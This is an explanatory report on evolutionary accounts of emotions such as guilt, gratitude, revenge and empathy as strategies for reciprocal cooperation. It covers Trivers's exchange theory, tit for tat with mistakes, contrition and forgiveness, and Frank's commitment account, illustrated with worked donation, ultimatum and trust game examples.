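# Can evolved emotions such as empathy and revenge be explained as strategies for reciprocal cooperation?

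## The question, the games and the terms

Reciprocal altruism is help that puts the helper at a disadvantage now but tends to bring help in return later. In 1971 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers set out conditions under which natural selection could favour such help between unrelated animals, and suggested that some human emotions evolved to manage it. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) describes how such emotions could alert a potential helper to another's need and prompt a response to cheats.

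Reciprocity does not require anything so elaborate. Stevens and Duque recount a 2008 experiment by Krams and colleagues on pied flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive off owls. An owl appeared near one pair's nest; one neighbouring pair came to help and another did not. An hour later, owls appeared at both neighbours' nests at once. Of 32 pairs, 30 flew to the neighbours who had helped them, two stayed at home, and none went to the neighbours who had not helped.

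Revenge raids among the Waorani of eastern Ecuador fit the pattern much less well. Waorani men used to answer the killing of a relative by raiding the killers' kin, who raided back, and this went on for decades. The anthropologist Stephen Beckerman and colleagues compared the raiding histories of 95 warriors with their marriages and children. Their paper, *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), reports that the more aggressive warriors had lower reproductive success than the milder ones. According to Penn State, they had no more wives, and fewer of their children lived to reproductive age. A correlation among 95 men cannot show that raiding itself caused this, and Napoleon Chagnon had earlier found the opposite among the Yanomamo of Venezuela. Still, the Waorani findings are hard to explain if vengefulness spread because it helped people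 reproduce.

People who return lost wallets pose the opposite difficulty, because they do good that nobody will reward. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Moral concerns override desire to profit from finding a lost wallet* (2019) describes an experiment with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant walked into a bank, museum, post office or hotel, claimed to have found the wallet, handed it to staff and hurried off. Each wallet had a transparent face that showed a grocery list and business cards with an e-mail address. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets that held no money and 51% of those that held $13.45. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the only countries where the team also tried $94.15, the rate for wallets with that amount was 72%. Most of the 279 economists and other experts the team surveyed had expected theft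 to increase with the amount of money.

A colleague may have seen the receptionist take the wallet, and an owner might search harder for $94 than for $13, so fear of being caught could explain part of the rise. In the team's later survey of more than 2,500 people, respondents said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing, which suggests another explanation.

### Function and motive

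Both puzzles look harder than they are when the word "why" covers two different questions. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which concern how it works. Evolutionary function is part of the ultimate explanation. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, define the function of a psychological mechanism as the effect that caused it to evolve. A motive is what the person feels and wants at the time.

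The motive for an act can differ completely from the reason the act evolved. Sex evolved because it leads to offspring, but as far as anyone knows, animals don't know of the connection, and people often have sex with no thought of children. *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (de Waal, 2008) uses this example to introduce "motivational autonomy", the independence of a motive from the evolutionary benefits behind it. Confusion arises partly because biologists borrowed words for motives and gave them another sense. In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's. The everyday word requires a conscious intention to help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out. De Waal's standard example of a biological altruist is a honeybee that dies stinging an intruder, though its state of mind is probably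 closer to aggression than to kindness.

Sympathy can be sincere even if it evolved because it helped sympathetic individuals reproduce. Suppose that individuals differ, partly by inheritance, in how much another's distress moves them. Those who are moved more will help more. If their help often enough goes to relatives, or to companions who later return it, they leave more descendants, and the tendency to be moved spreads. This process doesn't require anyone to calculate a return. De Waal adds that most animals could not, because the benefits come so long after the act that the animal is unlikely to connect the two. Helping in order to gain a later favour is possible, and de Waal calls it "intentionally selfish altruism", but a theory of reciprocal altruism does not imply that helpers have this aim.

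The honest receptionist's sincerity is therefore no evidence against an origin in self-interest. A ruinous feud also does not refute the idea that revenge evolved because it was beneficial, since a trait needs to benefit its bearers only on average over many generations. But if a theorist can dismiss every loss as an exception, no observation counts against the theory. McCullough and colleagues partly address this problem by asking whether the mechanism has the features its supposed function would require. For example, a system for deterring future harm should respond more to deliberate injury than to accidents, because the victim learns little from an accident about how the offender regards them. If people avenged both equally, that would be evidence against the deterrence hypothesis.

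### The emotions

This report treats an emotion as having four parts: a trigger, a feeling, an outward expression and an urge to act. For example, an insult triggers anger, and the angry person feels heated and wronged, glares or raises their voice, and wants to confront whoever insulted them. The parts don't always occur together, since someone can stay angry without showing it. Rival theories emphasize different parts. If an emotion evolved because of the urge it produces, it can serve its function just as well when hidden, but if it evolved because its expression warns or reassures other people, it has to be visible to work.

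Revenge is an act, distinct from the feeling of anger. Most anger ends in a complaint, a sulk or a demand for an apology, and some avengers wait for years and act coldly. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom McCullough and colleagues quote, defined revenge as an attempt, at some cost or risk to oneself, to impose suffering on those who have made one suffer, because they did so. McCullough and colleagues prefer to define revenge by its function, as the harm or the withholding of benefits that comes from a system that evolved to deter others. Elster's definition is more useful while that function is in dispute, because it lets researchers ask whether revenge deters without assuming that it does.

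Researchers disagree about how closely revenge depends on emotion. Adams (2013), in a commentary on McCullough and colleagues, argues that emotional reactions often shape revenge more than deliberate decisions do. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because people can weigh harms and benefits unconsciously, and they may experience that weighing as anger.

Guilt and shame are harder to tell apart, and everyday English barely distinguishes them. Guilt is about something a person did, usually to someone else, and brings an urge to confess, apologise or repair the damage. In shame, the whole person is seen as defective or disgraced, and the urge is to hide or placate others. People often feel both at once. The difference matters most when nobody knows about the offence. A receptionist who secretly keeps the wallet can feel guilty just from knowing what they did. With no accuser to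 face, they are less likely to feel shame, though people can feel it before an imagined audience.

Gratitude is a response to a benefit that the recipient believes was intended, and it motivates the recipient to repay the giver or at least treat them well. Forgiveness, as McCullough and colleagues define it, inhibits revenge and motivates the victim to show goodwill towards the offender. Empathy is the capacity to share or understand another's emotional state, and it comes in several forms that may have different evolutionary histories.

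### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the problem that these emotions might help to solve. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* starts from its simplest version, the donation game. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b, while defecting changes neither payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are as follows.

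| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| The player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they each get 0, when they could each have had 2 by cooperating. In a one-shot game, the players never meet again, so future rounds give them no reason to cooperate.

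If the game is repeated, so that after every round the same two players meet for another with probability w, a player can use tit for tat. This strategy, which Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton analysed in 1981, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's last move. Suppose one player who always defects joins a population in which everyone else plays tit for tat.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. Each earns b − c in the first round, reaches a second with probability w, a third with probability w², and so on, which gives an expected total of

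(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w).

The constant defector takes b from a partner who opens by cooperating. After that the partner defects too, and the defector gets nothing more, so the total is b. Tit for tat resists the defector if

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, and therefore w ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. A game with w = 1/3 lasts one and a half rounds on average, so tit for tat earns 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as a defector. At w = 1/2 tit for tat earns 4 to the defector's 3, and at w = 1/5 it earns only 2.5. The tie at w = 1/3 holds only while defectors are vanishingly rare, so strictly w has to be a little higher. When w is zero, as it roughly is between a receptionist and the stranger who owns the wallet, no positive cost satisfies the condition.

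This famous result was derived for a population in which tit for tat is already common and nobody makes mistakes. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 1 in the first round of each game and never recovers it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns retaliating, much as in a feud, until the game ends or another mistake interrupts them.

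Limited memory also makes reciprocity harder. In a 2011 experiment summarised by Stevens and Duque, Stevens and colleagues found that people remembered a partner's last move less accurately the more partners they had and the more encounters came in between. In simulations with similar error rates, tit for tat did not evolve easily. A general liking or dislike for each partner requires less memory than an exact record of past moves, which gives some reason to expect evolved reciprocity to rely on emotions.

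Experimenters use three other games to study how people treat one another, usually with real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another. If the second player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise both get nothing. In the trust game, one player decides how much of a sum to send to another, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, typically by three. The second player then decides how much, if any, to send back. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number greater than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing.

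### Five accounts and four disputes

There are five competing accounts of these emotions, although some could be true together. Trivers began the exchange account, in which emotions such as gratitude, guilt and anger regulate give and take between partners who deal with each other repeatedly. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argue for a commitment account, in which emotions bind people to carry out threats and keep promises, and so lead others to believe them. McCullough and colleagues defend the deterrence account, in which anger and revenge evolved because they change how other people treat the avenger afterwards. Theorists of strong reciprocity argue that people will reward cooperators and punish cheats at a net loss to themselves, even with no prospect of future gain, and that this readiness spread because it helped groups to cooperate. De Waal favours the care account,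 in which empathy evolved in parents looking after their young and only later extended to others.

Much of the argument between them concerns four unsettled questions. The first is whether people can read each other's dispositions well enough to tell a committed person from a mimic, who shows the same signs without the commitment. The second is why people act on these emotions towards strangers they will never meet again. The third is whether guilt and gratitude lead people to repair harm and repay favours, as the exchange account claims. The fourth is what revenge achieves outside the laboratory, where its target has relatives and can strike back.

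## The view that emotions regulate repeated exchange

*The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) begins with the example of a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying if no one helps him. A rescuer who jumps in has a one in twenty chance of drowning, in which case both die; otherwise both live. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But if their positions are later reversed and the first man jumps in, each has reduced his chance of dying from one in two to about one in ten, which combines a one in twenty risk as victim with a one in twenty risk as rescuer.

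The arrangement breaks down if people can accept rescue and never provide it, because they get the benefit without the risk. Trivers therefore argues that helping can spread only if helpers stop helping those who don't reciprocate. He expects this to work best when individuals have many occasions to help over a lifetime, deal repeatedly with the same few others, and can give each other roughly equal benefits at roughly equal sacrifice. Long lives and little movement between groups make these conditions more likely. A strong dominance hierarchy makes them less likely, since a dominant animal can often take what it wants. Trivers thought human ancestors met the conditions well because they lived in small, stable groups and depended on one another for food, tools and care when sick.

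Some cheats return nothing. Trivers was more interested in "subtle" cheats, who reciprocate but try to give less than their partner would have given in the same position. They are hard to catch because friends exchange many kinds of favour over many years, and nobody can say exactly how much meat the loan of an axe is worth. He proposed that selection therefore favoured a set of emotions that regulate both a person's own temptation to cheat and their reaction to cheating by others.

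### The emotions and their imitations

Trivers's argument starts with friendship. People enjoy helping those they like, which rewards them long before any favour is returned but also makes them easy to exploit. Trivers thinks moralistic aggression, the indignation people feel at unfair treatment, evolved to protect them. It stops the victim from continuing to give, frightens the cheat into behaving better and, in extreme cases, leads people to injure, kill or exile the cheat. He notes that this anger often seems far out of proportion to the offence, and that friends sometimes kill each other over trifles. He argues that small shortfalls in what a partner gives back add up over a lifetime, so people can benefit from reacting fiercely once they discover a partner's tendency to cheat.

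Sympathy and gratitude adjust help to its costs and benefits. Sympathy grows with the other person's need, so it directs help to where it does the most good. Gratitude grows with both the size of the benefit and the giver's sacrifice. Trivers cites a 1968 experiment by Dean Pruitt in which people were more generous in return for a gift of 80% of one dollar than for 20% of four dollars. Both gifts were worth 80 cents, so the recipients were responding to how much the giver had sacrificed.

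Guilt prevents a valuable relationship from ending. If a cheat's partner finds out and cuts off all help, both lose the benefits of future exchange. Trivers suggests that guilt evolved partly because it makes cheats compensate their victims and behave better afterwards. This explains guilt over an offence that the victim has discovered or may well discover. It explains guilt over an offence that nobody could discover less easily, and only by supposing that our ancestors were often wrong about what would stay secret.

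Once these emotions exist, people can gain by imitating them. Feigned generosity may win real friendship, and feigned indignation may extract compensation from someone who did nothing wrong. Cheats who act guilty may persuade their victims that they have reformed, and then cheat again. People can also exaggerate their distress to attract sympathy, or pretend to be grateful so that a giver expects a return that never comes. Trivers argues that selection favoured these shams too, and that trust and suspicion evolved in response, as ways to tell genuine partners from false ones.

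People should then be suspicious of motives as well as acts. Someone who makes amends only after calculating that it benefits them may cheat later, when discovery is less likely or the victim is unlikely to survive. Rosas (2007), in *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*, builds on this passage to argue against a common reading of Trivers, in which all reciprocal altruism is disguised self-interest. If people choose partners by their motives, and judge those motives accurately, then people who care about others for their own sake will get more cooperation than people who help only when it benefits them, and sincere concern will spread because it benefits those who have it. Rosas compares this concern to parental care, where parents who love their children neglect them less often than parents who look after them only when it seems worthwhile.

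The argument depends heavily on people judging sincerity accurately. Trivers's own list of shams is a reason to doubt that they can, since cheats can copy any sign of sincerity. Rosas accepts that Trivers expected each person to have both altruistic and cheating tendencies. This creates another difficulty, because an account that allows for both real and false emotion could fit almost any behaviour. It is testable only where it predicts when each should appear. For example, people who feel little guilt should cheat much more when they are unlikely to get caught, while guilt-prone people should change less.

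There is some evidence that people are especially good at spotting cheats. Smaniotto (2004), in *'You scratch my back and I scratch yours' versus 'Love thy neighbour'*, describes experiments by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that used a logic puzzle with four cards. One rule was "If one goes to Boston, then one takes the subway". To find violations, a person has to turn over the cards for a trip to Boston and a journey by train. People did much better on puzzles with the same logical form when the rule was a social contract, such as "If you take the benefit, then you pay the cost". Cosmides and Tooby concluded that humans have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats, though other psychologists attribute the result to a more general skill with rules about what people may and must do. The experiments tested reasoning, so they do not show whether a feeling of suspicion helps people detect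 cheats.

### What mistakes do to tit for tat

Trivers noted that repeated opportunities to help have the structure of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat captures one part of his account, the refusal to go on helping someone who doesn't help back. It has no counterpart to guilt or forgiveness, but neither is needed if no one makes mistakes.

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit for tat in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. After a run of cooperation, Ann defects by accident, so she gets 3 and Bob gets −1. In the next round Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation, which reverses their payoffs. They keep alternating this way, each averaging 1 a round instead of 2. A second mistake restores cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates instead. But the player due to cooperate could just as easily defect by mistake, and then both defect and get nothing until one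 of them makes another mistake.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, calculate that in an endless game with occasional mistakes, two tit-for-tat players earn the simple average of the four possible payoffs, which here is (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because it lengthens both the peaceful spells and the feuds.

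Forgiveness is one remedy. A generous tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation, and cooperates after a defection with some probability q. Tit for two tats, in which a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, also overlooks single mistakes, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round. That partner alternates between payoffs of 3 and 2, averaging 2.5 instead of the 2 earned by always cooperating. As *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out, generous tit for tat avoids this problem by making forgiveness random.

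There is a limit to how forgiving a player can safely be. Suppose Bob's partner plays generous tit for tat. Cooperating costs Bob c now and raises the chance that his partner cooperates in the next round from q to 1. That increase is worth b(1 − q) to him, but only if there is a next round, which happens with probability w. Cooperating therefore pays if

wb(1 − q) ≥ c, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − c/(wb).

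With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive up to two thirds of defections when w, the probability of another round, is close to 1. The limit falls to one third at w = 1/2 and to zero at w = 1/3, the threshold for tit for tat.

The other remedy, contrite tit for tat, resembles guilt. Each player has a standing, good or bad. Defecting without provocation puts a player in bad standing, and cooperating restores good standing. A player in good standing who retaliates against one in bad standing stays in good standing. A contrite player defects only when she is in good standing and her partner is not. So if Ann defects by accident, she cooperates in the next round while Bob retaliates. She doesn't retaliate in turn, and both cooperate after that.

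The table compares these strategies when b = 3 and c = 1, with a generous player who forgives one defection in three. It includes win-stay, lose-shift (or Pavlov), in which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. The middle columns describe a long game between two players with the same strategy.

| Strategy | After one accidental defection | Combined loss from the mistake | Expected payoff over ten rounds against a constant defector |
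|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | They take turns defecting until another mistake | 2 a round | −1 |
| Generous tit for tat | Two retaliations on average, then cooperation | 6 on average | −4 |
| Contrite tit for tat | One retaliation, then cooperation | 4 | −1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round in which both defect, then cooperation | 6 | −5 |

Contrite players lose little to defectors because they apologise only for their own offences. A constant defector takes advantage of them once and then gets nothing. Generous players keep losing to defectors, which makes it harder for generosity to become established. If a few newcomers enter a population of constant defectors and games last ten rounds on average, then, ignoring mistakes, tit-for-tat or contrite players do better than the defectors when more than 1 in 21 of their games are with each other. Generous players need more than 1 in 6.

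Contrition works badly, though, when people disagree about what happened. If Bob wrongly believes that Ann defected, he retaliates. Ann sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too. Neither believes they have done anything wrong, so neither accepts punishment, and they go back to averaging 1 a round. Two generous players would recover, because either can let the matter drop without settling who was at fault. This is a reason for people to have both guilt, for offences they know they committed, and forgiveness, for disputes in which each side blames the other. The right mixture also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found generosity highly effective among players who had not adapted to mistakes, and contrition even better at restoring cooperation among players who had.

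Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated evolution. They started 100 populations with only constant defectors and introduced new strategies at random, under a strong temptation to defect. Contrite tit for tat or close variants took over in 79 of them. With a weaker temptation the figure was 71. The simulated players sometimes made the wrong move but never misperceived one, so the simulations left out the kind of mistake that defeats contrition. The researchers also supplied the rules about standing. Their results show that guilt-like behaviour can evolve once everyone agrees on who is in the wrong, but don't explain how people came to agree. They observe that many other conventions might work, and that a theory of why one evolved rather than another could help explain human guilt and fairness.

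The models don't point specifically to guilt and forgiveness either. When players don't track each other's standing, evolutionary simulations tend to favour win-stay, lose-shift, which resembles neither emotion. A player who uses it will exploit an unconditional cooperator for as long as possible. But *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reports little sign in experiments that people play this way. Most seem to use tit for tat or something close to it, to defect constantly, or to cooperate until the partner's first defection and never again.

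People become more forgiving when they know that mistakes happen. Rossetti and Hilbe describe an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in which some of the players' choices were reversed. Participants said that they tended to treat a partner's first defection as an error and retaliated only after several. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit for tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect. These results are consistent with the strategies that do well in the models, but they don't show that an emotion produced the behaviour.

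### Why a feeling?

A computer program of a few lines can play contrite tit for tat without feeling remorse. Pied flycatchers help neighbours who have helped them, and nobody knows what, if anything, they feel about it. Rossetti and Hilbe say that models of this kind leave emotions out because their purpose is to find which behaviour succeeds, whatever mechanism produces it. The success of a guilt-like strategy is therefore weak evidence that guilt evolved to carry it out.

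Defining the terms answers part of the objection. Smaniotto, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, uses "emotion" for the internal program that connects a situation to a response, and "feeling" for the experience that goes with it. In that sense, any creature that plays contrite tit for tat needs something like an emotion, because it needs some mechanism to carry out the rule. This doesn't explain why the mechanism works through wanting, unease and anger. One reason may be flexibility. Curry's *Morality as Natural History* summarises David Hume's view that passion sets the goals of action and reason works out how to achieve them. A player in the donation game has only two moves, but someone who has let a friend down can apologise, repair the damage or do them a favour next month, and a desire to put things right leaves that choice open.

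Robert Frank argued more specifically in 1988 that emotions counteract impatience. Cheating brings a gain now and a loss later, and people give too much weight to the present. Suppose Ann, playing against a tit-for-tat partner, can save 1 by defecting today but will then lose 3 in the next round. If that round has a 90% chance of happening, the expected loss is 2.7, and she should cooperate. But if temptation makes her value the next round at only 20% of its worth, the expected loss feels like 0.54, and she cheats. Guilt that feels worse than losing 0.46 today would stop her. On this view, the feeling has to be unpleasant and immediate because it competes with an immediate reward. One objection is that selection could have made people more patient instead, although impatience may well have been useful in other ways, such as getting people to eat food before it spoiled.

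Experimenters could test this idea by varying the delay between the gain from cheating and the resulting loss. If guilt corrects for impatience, people who feel little guilt should cheat most when the gain is immediate and the loss is far off. They should behave more like guilt-prone people when the gain and the loss come at the same time.

Another answer is that emotions spare people calculation. Damasio argued that nobody can weigh every possible response to a situation, and that emotions pick out the ones that worked before. Smaniotto mentions his case studies of neurological patients who had lost emotion and could not make decisions, though such damage may impair other abilities too. One test is whether people who have forgotten what a partner did still feel warm or cool towards them and act on that feeling. Even a positive result would not explain much about feelings, because tit for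 tat also spares people calculation, since it requires them to remember only the partner's last move.

Trivers suggests that emotions scale a person's response to the size of the favour or injury. Someone who reacted to a late reply as they would to a theft would soon lose their partners. In *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation*, Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues (2024) develop a related view, that social emotions evolved by natural selection to handle problems of how people value one another. This is the easiest of the three answers to test, because it implies that gratitude should rise with the benefit and with what the giver gave up, and anger with the harm. Pruitt's 80-cent gifts offer slight support for it. But a rule can also scale a response, by multiplication, so the evidence supports an internal measure of benefits, sacrifices and harms more than it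 supports a feeling.

Of the three arguments, only the one from impatience gives a reason why guilt hurts. None explains why there is any conscious experience, since an unconscious signal with the same effect on behaviour would have spread just as well. The exchange account is better understood as a theory of what triggers these emotions, how strong they are and what they make people do.

### Friends, debts and the future

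Smaniotto raises a different objection, that friends don't keep score. A friend whose wallet has been stolen might borrow money, ask for a lift to the police station a few days later, and want another loan three weeks after that. Someone keeping a strict account would be indignant by then, but many people would help again because he needs it. Smaniotto cites research by Robert Hays in which the closeness of a friendship correlated more strongly with the sum of its benefits and costs than with benefits minus costs. She concludes that a bonding mechanism, which responds to need, also supports reciprocal altruism and may be older than scorekeeping.

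This counts against the idea that emotions track the current balance of favours. It is weaker evidence against the exchange account as a whole, because selection should depend on what a partner is likely to contribute in future. A friend who has not repaid two loans may still be the person most likely to help in an emergency. The account therefore predicts that, for the same offence, people will feel more guilt towards a partner who has more to offer and is harder to replace, and will forgive such a partner more readily. Gratitude and guilt should weaken when no further dealings are likely, for instance when a colleague is about to move abroad.

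The limit on forgiveness derived above, 1 − c/(wb), makes part of this prediction more precise. People should forgive less as the chance of another round falls, and more as the benefits of cooperation grow. For example, when c = 1 and w = 1/2, doubling b from 3 to 6 raises the limit from one third to two thirds.

Behaviour in experiments broadly follows this pattern. Rossetti and Hilbe report an analysis of 15 studies in which people cooperated more when another round was more likely. They also report an experiment in which people used more lenient strategies when the rewards for cooperation were higher. When players know how long the game will last, they tend to cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and even by the end cooperation stayed high until round eight. However, a player without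 emotions might do the same by counting the remaining rounds. A proper test would have to measure guilt and gratitude themselves while varying the partner's future value. It would also have to account for people often cooperating in one-shot games, where that value should be zero.

The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Trivers's argument that people should distrust partners who would cheat once a victim was unlikely to survive. If sympathy and guilt faded as soon as a friend fell mortally ill, they would be no more reliable than calculated self-interest, and anyone who noticed would have good reason to choose a different friend. An emotion can make a person trustworthy only if it persists, at least sometimes, after the relationship has stopped benefiting that person.

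## The view that emotions are commitments

People want friends who will stand by them when they have nothing left to offer, and the commitment account starts from this kind of demand. If others can foresee that an emotion will make someone keep a promise or carry out a threat even when doing so is no longer in that person's interest, they treat that person better from the start.

### From a kidnapper to a stolen briefcase

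The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* analysed bargaining and deterrence. Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, retells one of Schelling's examples. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent, but both realise that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free, so the kidnapper concludes that he has to kill him. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something he could be blackmailed over or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The victim would then have a reason to keep his promise, because talking would be worse for him than staying silent.

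Chapman's *Legal Analysis of Economics* describes the general problem that a person can have a reason to commit to an act but no reason to carry it out when the time comes. Blackmail solves this problem by adding an external penalty, and Frank proposes that emotions add an internal one. A victim who would feel terrible guilt if he broke his word can make a credible promise without blackmail, provided that the kidnapper can tell he would feel that guilt.

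Jack Hirshleifer had already given emotions this role in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, which circulated in 1984 and was published in 1987. He let a person's preferences depend on what someone else has just done. To see why this matters, suppose Ann and Bob play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and Bob sees Ann's move before making his own. If Bob cares only about his own payoff, he defects whatever Ann does, so she defects too and both get nothing. Suppose instead that Ann knows Bob is kind to everyone and always cooperates. She gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so she defects and Bob gets −1. Bob does well only if he is grateful to people who help him and angry with people who don't. Ann then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so she cooperates, and Bob gets 2 as well. He could get 3 by defecting after she cooperates, but his gratitude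 stops him. The commitment account therefore predicts emotions that respond to how others behave, and gives less reason to expect uniform benevolence.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes would benefit the people who had them. His 1988 book illustrates the answer with a theft. Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith covets. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has nothing to gain from discouraging later thefts. If he cares only about money, he will not sue, because that would leave him $100 worse off. Smith can work this out, so he steals the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious enough to sue whatever it costs, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones's temper protects his property without the expense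 of a lawsuit.

Frank thought a big enough gain could lead people to act against their emotions. He compared an emotion to a tax on doing so. Someone who is wronged and doesn't retaliate goes on feeling resentful, much as someone who doesn't eat goes on feeling hungry. Frank credited Schelling, Hirshleifer and several others with the idea that "irrational" dispositions can be profitable, but thought they had left out how anyone would recognise such a disposition in another person.

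### Working backwards

Game theorists analyse these situations by backward induction, working out what the last player will do in each possible position and then what the player before will do in anticipation. Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen applied this method to Frank's idea in a 2021 review, which van Veelen summarises in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (Cambridge University Press). They argue that researchers have focused too much on the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once. Commitment matters most when one person must act first and guess what the other will do.

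In an ultimatum game where the proposer has 4 euros to divide and can offer only whole euros, a responder who cares only about money will accept 1 euro, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers 1, or even 0, which a purely selfish responder has no reason to refuse. But if any offer below 2 would make the responder angry enough to reject it, and the proposer knows this, then offering 0 or 1 leaves the proposer with nothing, offering 2 leaves 2, and offering 3 leaves 1. A selfish proposer therefore offers 2. Rejecting an offer of 1 would have cost the responder 1 euro, but the proposer never makes that offer.

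In a simple trust game, the trustor has 3 euros and either keeps them or sends them all to the trustee. Sending them doubles the amount to 6, and the trustee can return 0, 2, 4 or 6. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so the trustor, foreseeing this, keeps the 3 euros and the trustee gets nothing. But if the trustor knows that guilt would make the trustee return 4, both do better when the trustor sends the money. The trustor ends up with 4 euros instead of 3, and the trustee with 2 instead of 0.

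Returning the 4 euros is a sacrifice, since the trustee could have kept all 6. But the trustee would not have received the 6 if nobody had expected any to be returned. In every case of commitment, according to Van Veelen, the act lowers fitness when it is performed, but being disposed to perform it raises fitness beforehand. The players don't need to meet again, because the trustee's reward comes before the sacrifice. They don't need to be related either, because each gains individually.

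The same reasoning may explain why people care so much about sincerity in their friends. Suppose two friends are each lucky half the time, independently. A lucky friend has 3 and an unlucky one has 0, but if only one is lucky, that friend can help, which leaves both with 2. Without help, each averages 1.5. If both always help, each averages 1.75. A fair-weather friend who accepts help but never gives it averages 2 and leaves the loyal partner with 1.25. Everyone therefore wants a friend who would help, and has reason to worry about friends who only seem willing to.

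The commitment account fits the way people say "you would have done the same for me" when they help a friend who has never had the chance to help them and probably never will. The exchange account implies that the helper gains little from such a friendship, but in the commitment account both friends have already benefited from their commitment to help each other, just as people benefit from home insurance even if their house never burns down.

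### How much others have to know

Commitment doesn't require the same two players to meet repeatedly, but it may still depend on how they have behaved before. Smith presumably knows about Jones's temper from having watched him lose it. If past behaviour convinces people, a calculating person can build up a suitable record without feeling the emotion. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found something like this in a 2003 ultimatum game experiment. When proposers could see what a responder had accepted from others, responders held out for more. Some of them must have been doing so to build a reputation. But responders who had no reputation to protect still turned down low offers, which suggests that some were committed to refusing them.

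Frank argues that people don't have to judge each other perfectly, any more than a weather forecast has to be certain to be useful. How accurate they must be depends on the game. In the ultimatum game above, suppose that an ordinary responder gets 1 euro. A committed responder gets 2 euros from a proposer who recognises the commitment. A proposer who misses it offers 1 euro, which the committed responder rejects, getting nothing. Commitment then earns more on average if proposers recognise it more than half the time. If proposers also mistake ordinary responders for committed ones as often as they miss committed ones, the threshold rises to two thirds.

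The trust game is more demanding. Suppose half of all trustees are committed to returning 4 euros, the other half would return nothing, and trustors judge which kind they face correctly 80% of the time. A trustor who sends 3 euros to someone who seems trustworthy can expect 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 euros back, so sending the money is worthwhile. Committed trustees then average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 euros and uncommitted ones 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. At 70% accuracy, the trustor expects only 2.8 euros back and does better to keep the money, which leaves both kinds of trustee with nothing.

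It is even harder for commitment to spread when it is rare. If trustors' judgments are 80% accurate and fewer than about 43% of trustees are committed, too many of those who seem trustworthy are impostors for anyone to risk trusting them. A rare trustee who felt guilt would gain nothing from it unless trustors could find out more about trustees or learn to seek out such people. Guilt might first have become common for another reason, such as its value in repeated exchange, and then made one-off promises believable. If so, the two accounts describe successive stages in the same emotion's history.

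Promises may make commitment easier to recognise, because they tell the other person what to expect. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson tested this in 2004 with a game in which the first player could keep 60 kronor or invest them to produce 100. The second player then proposed how to split the 100, and the first player could accept or reject the offer. A selfish second player would offer next to nothing, so a selfish first player would not invest. When first players could threaten to reject low offers, they got better ones, and more of them invested. Investment rose further when second players could make promises, which they mostly kept. The rules did not punish broken promises, so a theory in which people care only about money cannot easily explain why the promises worked.

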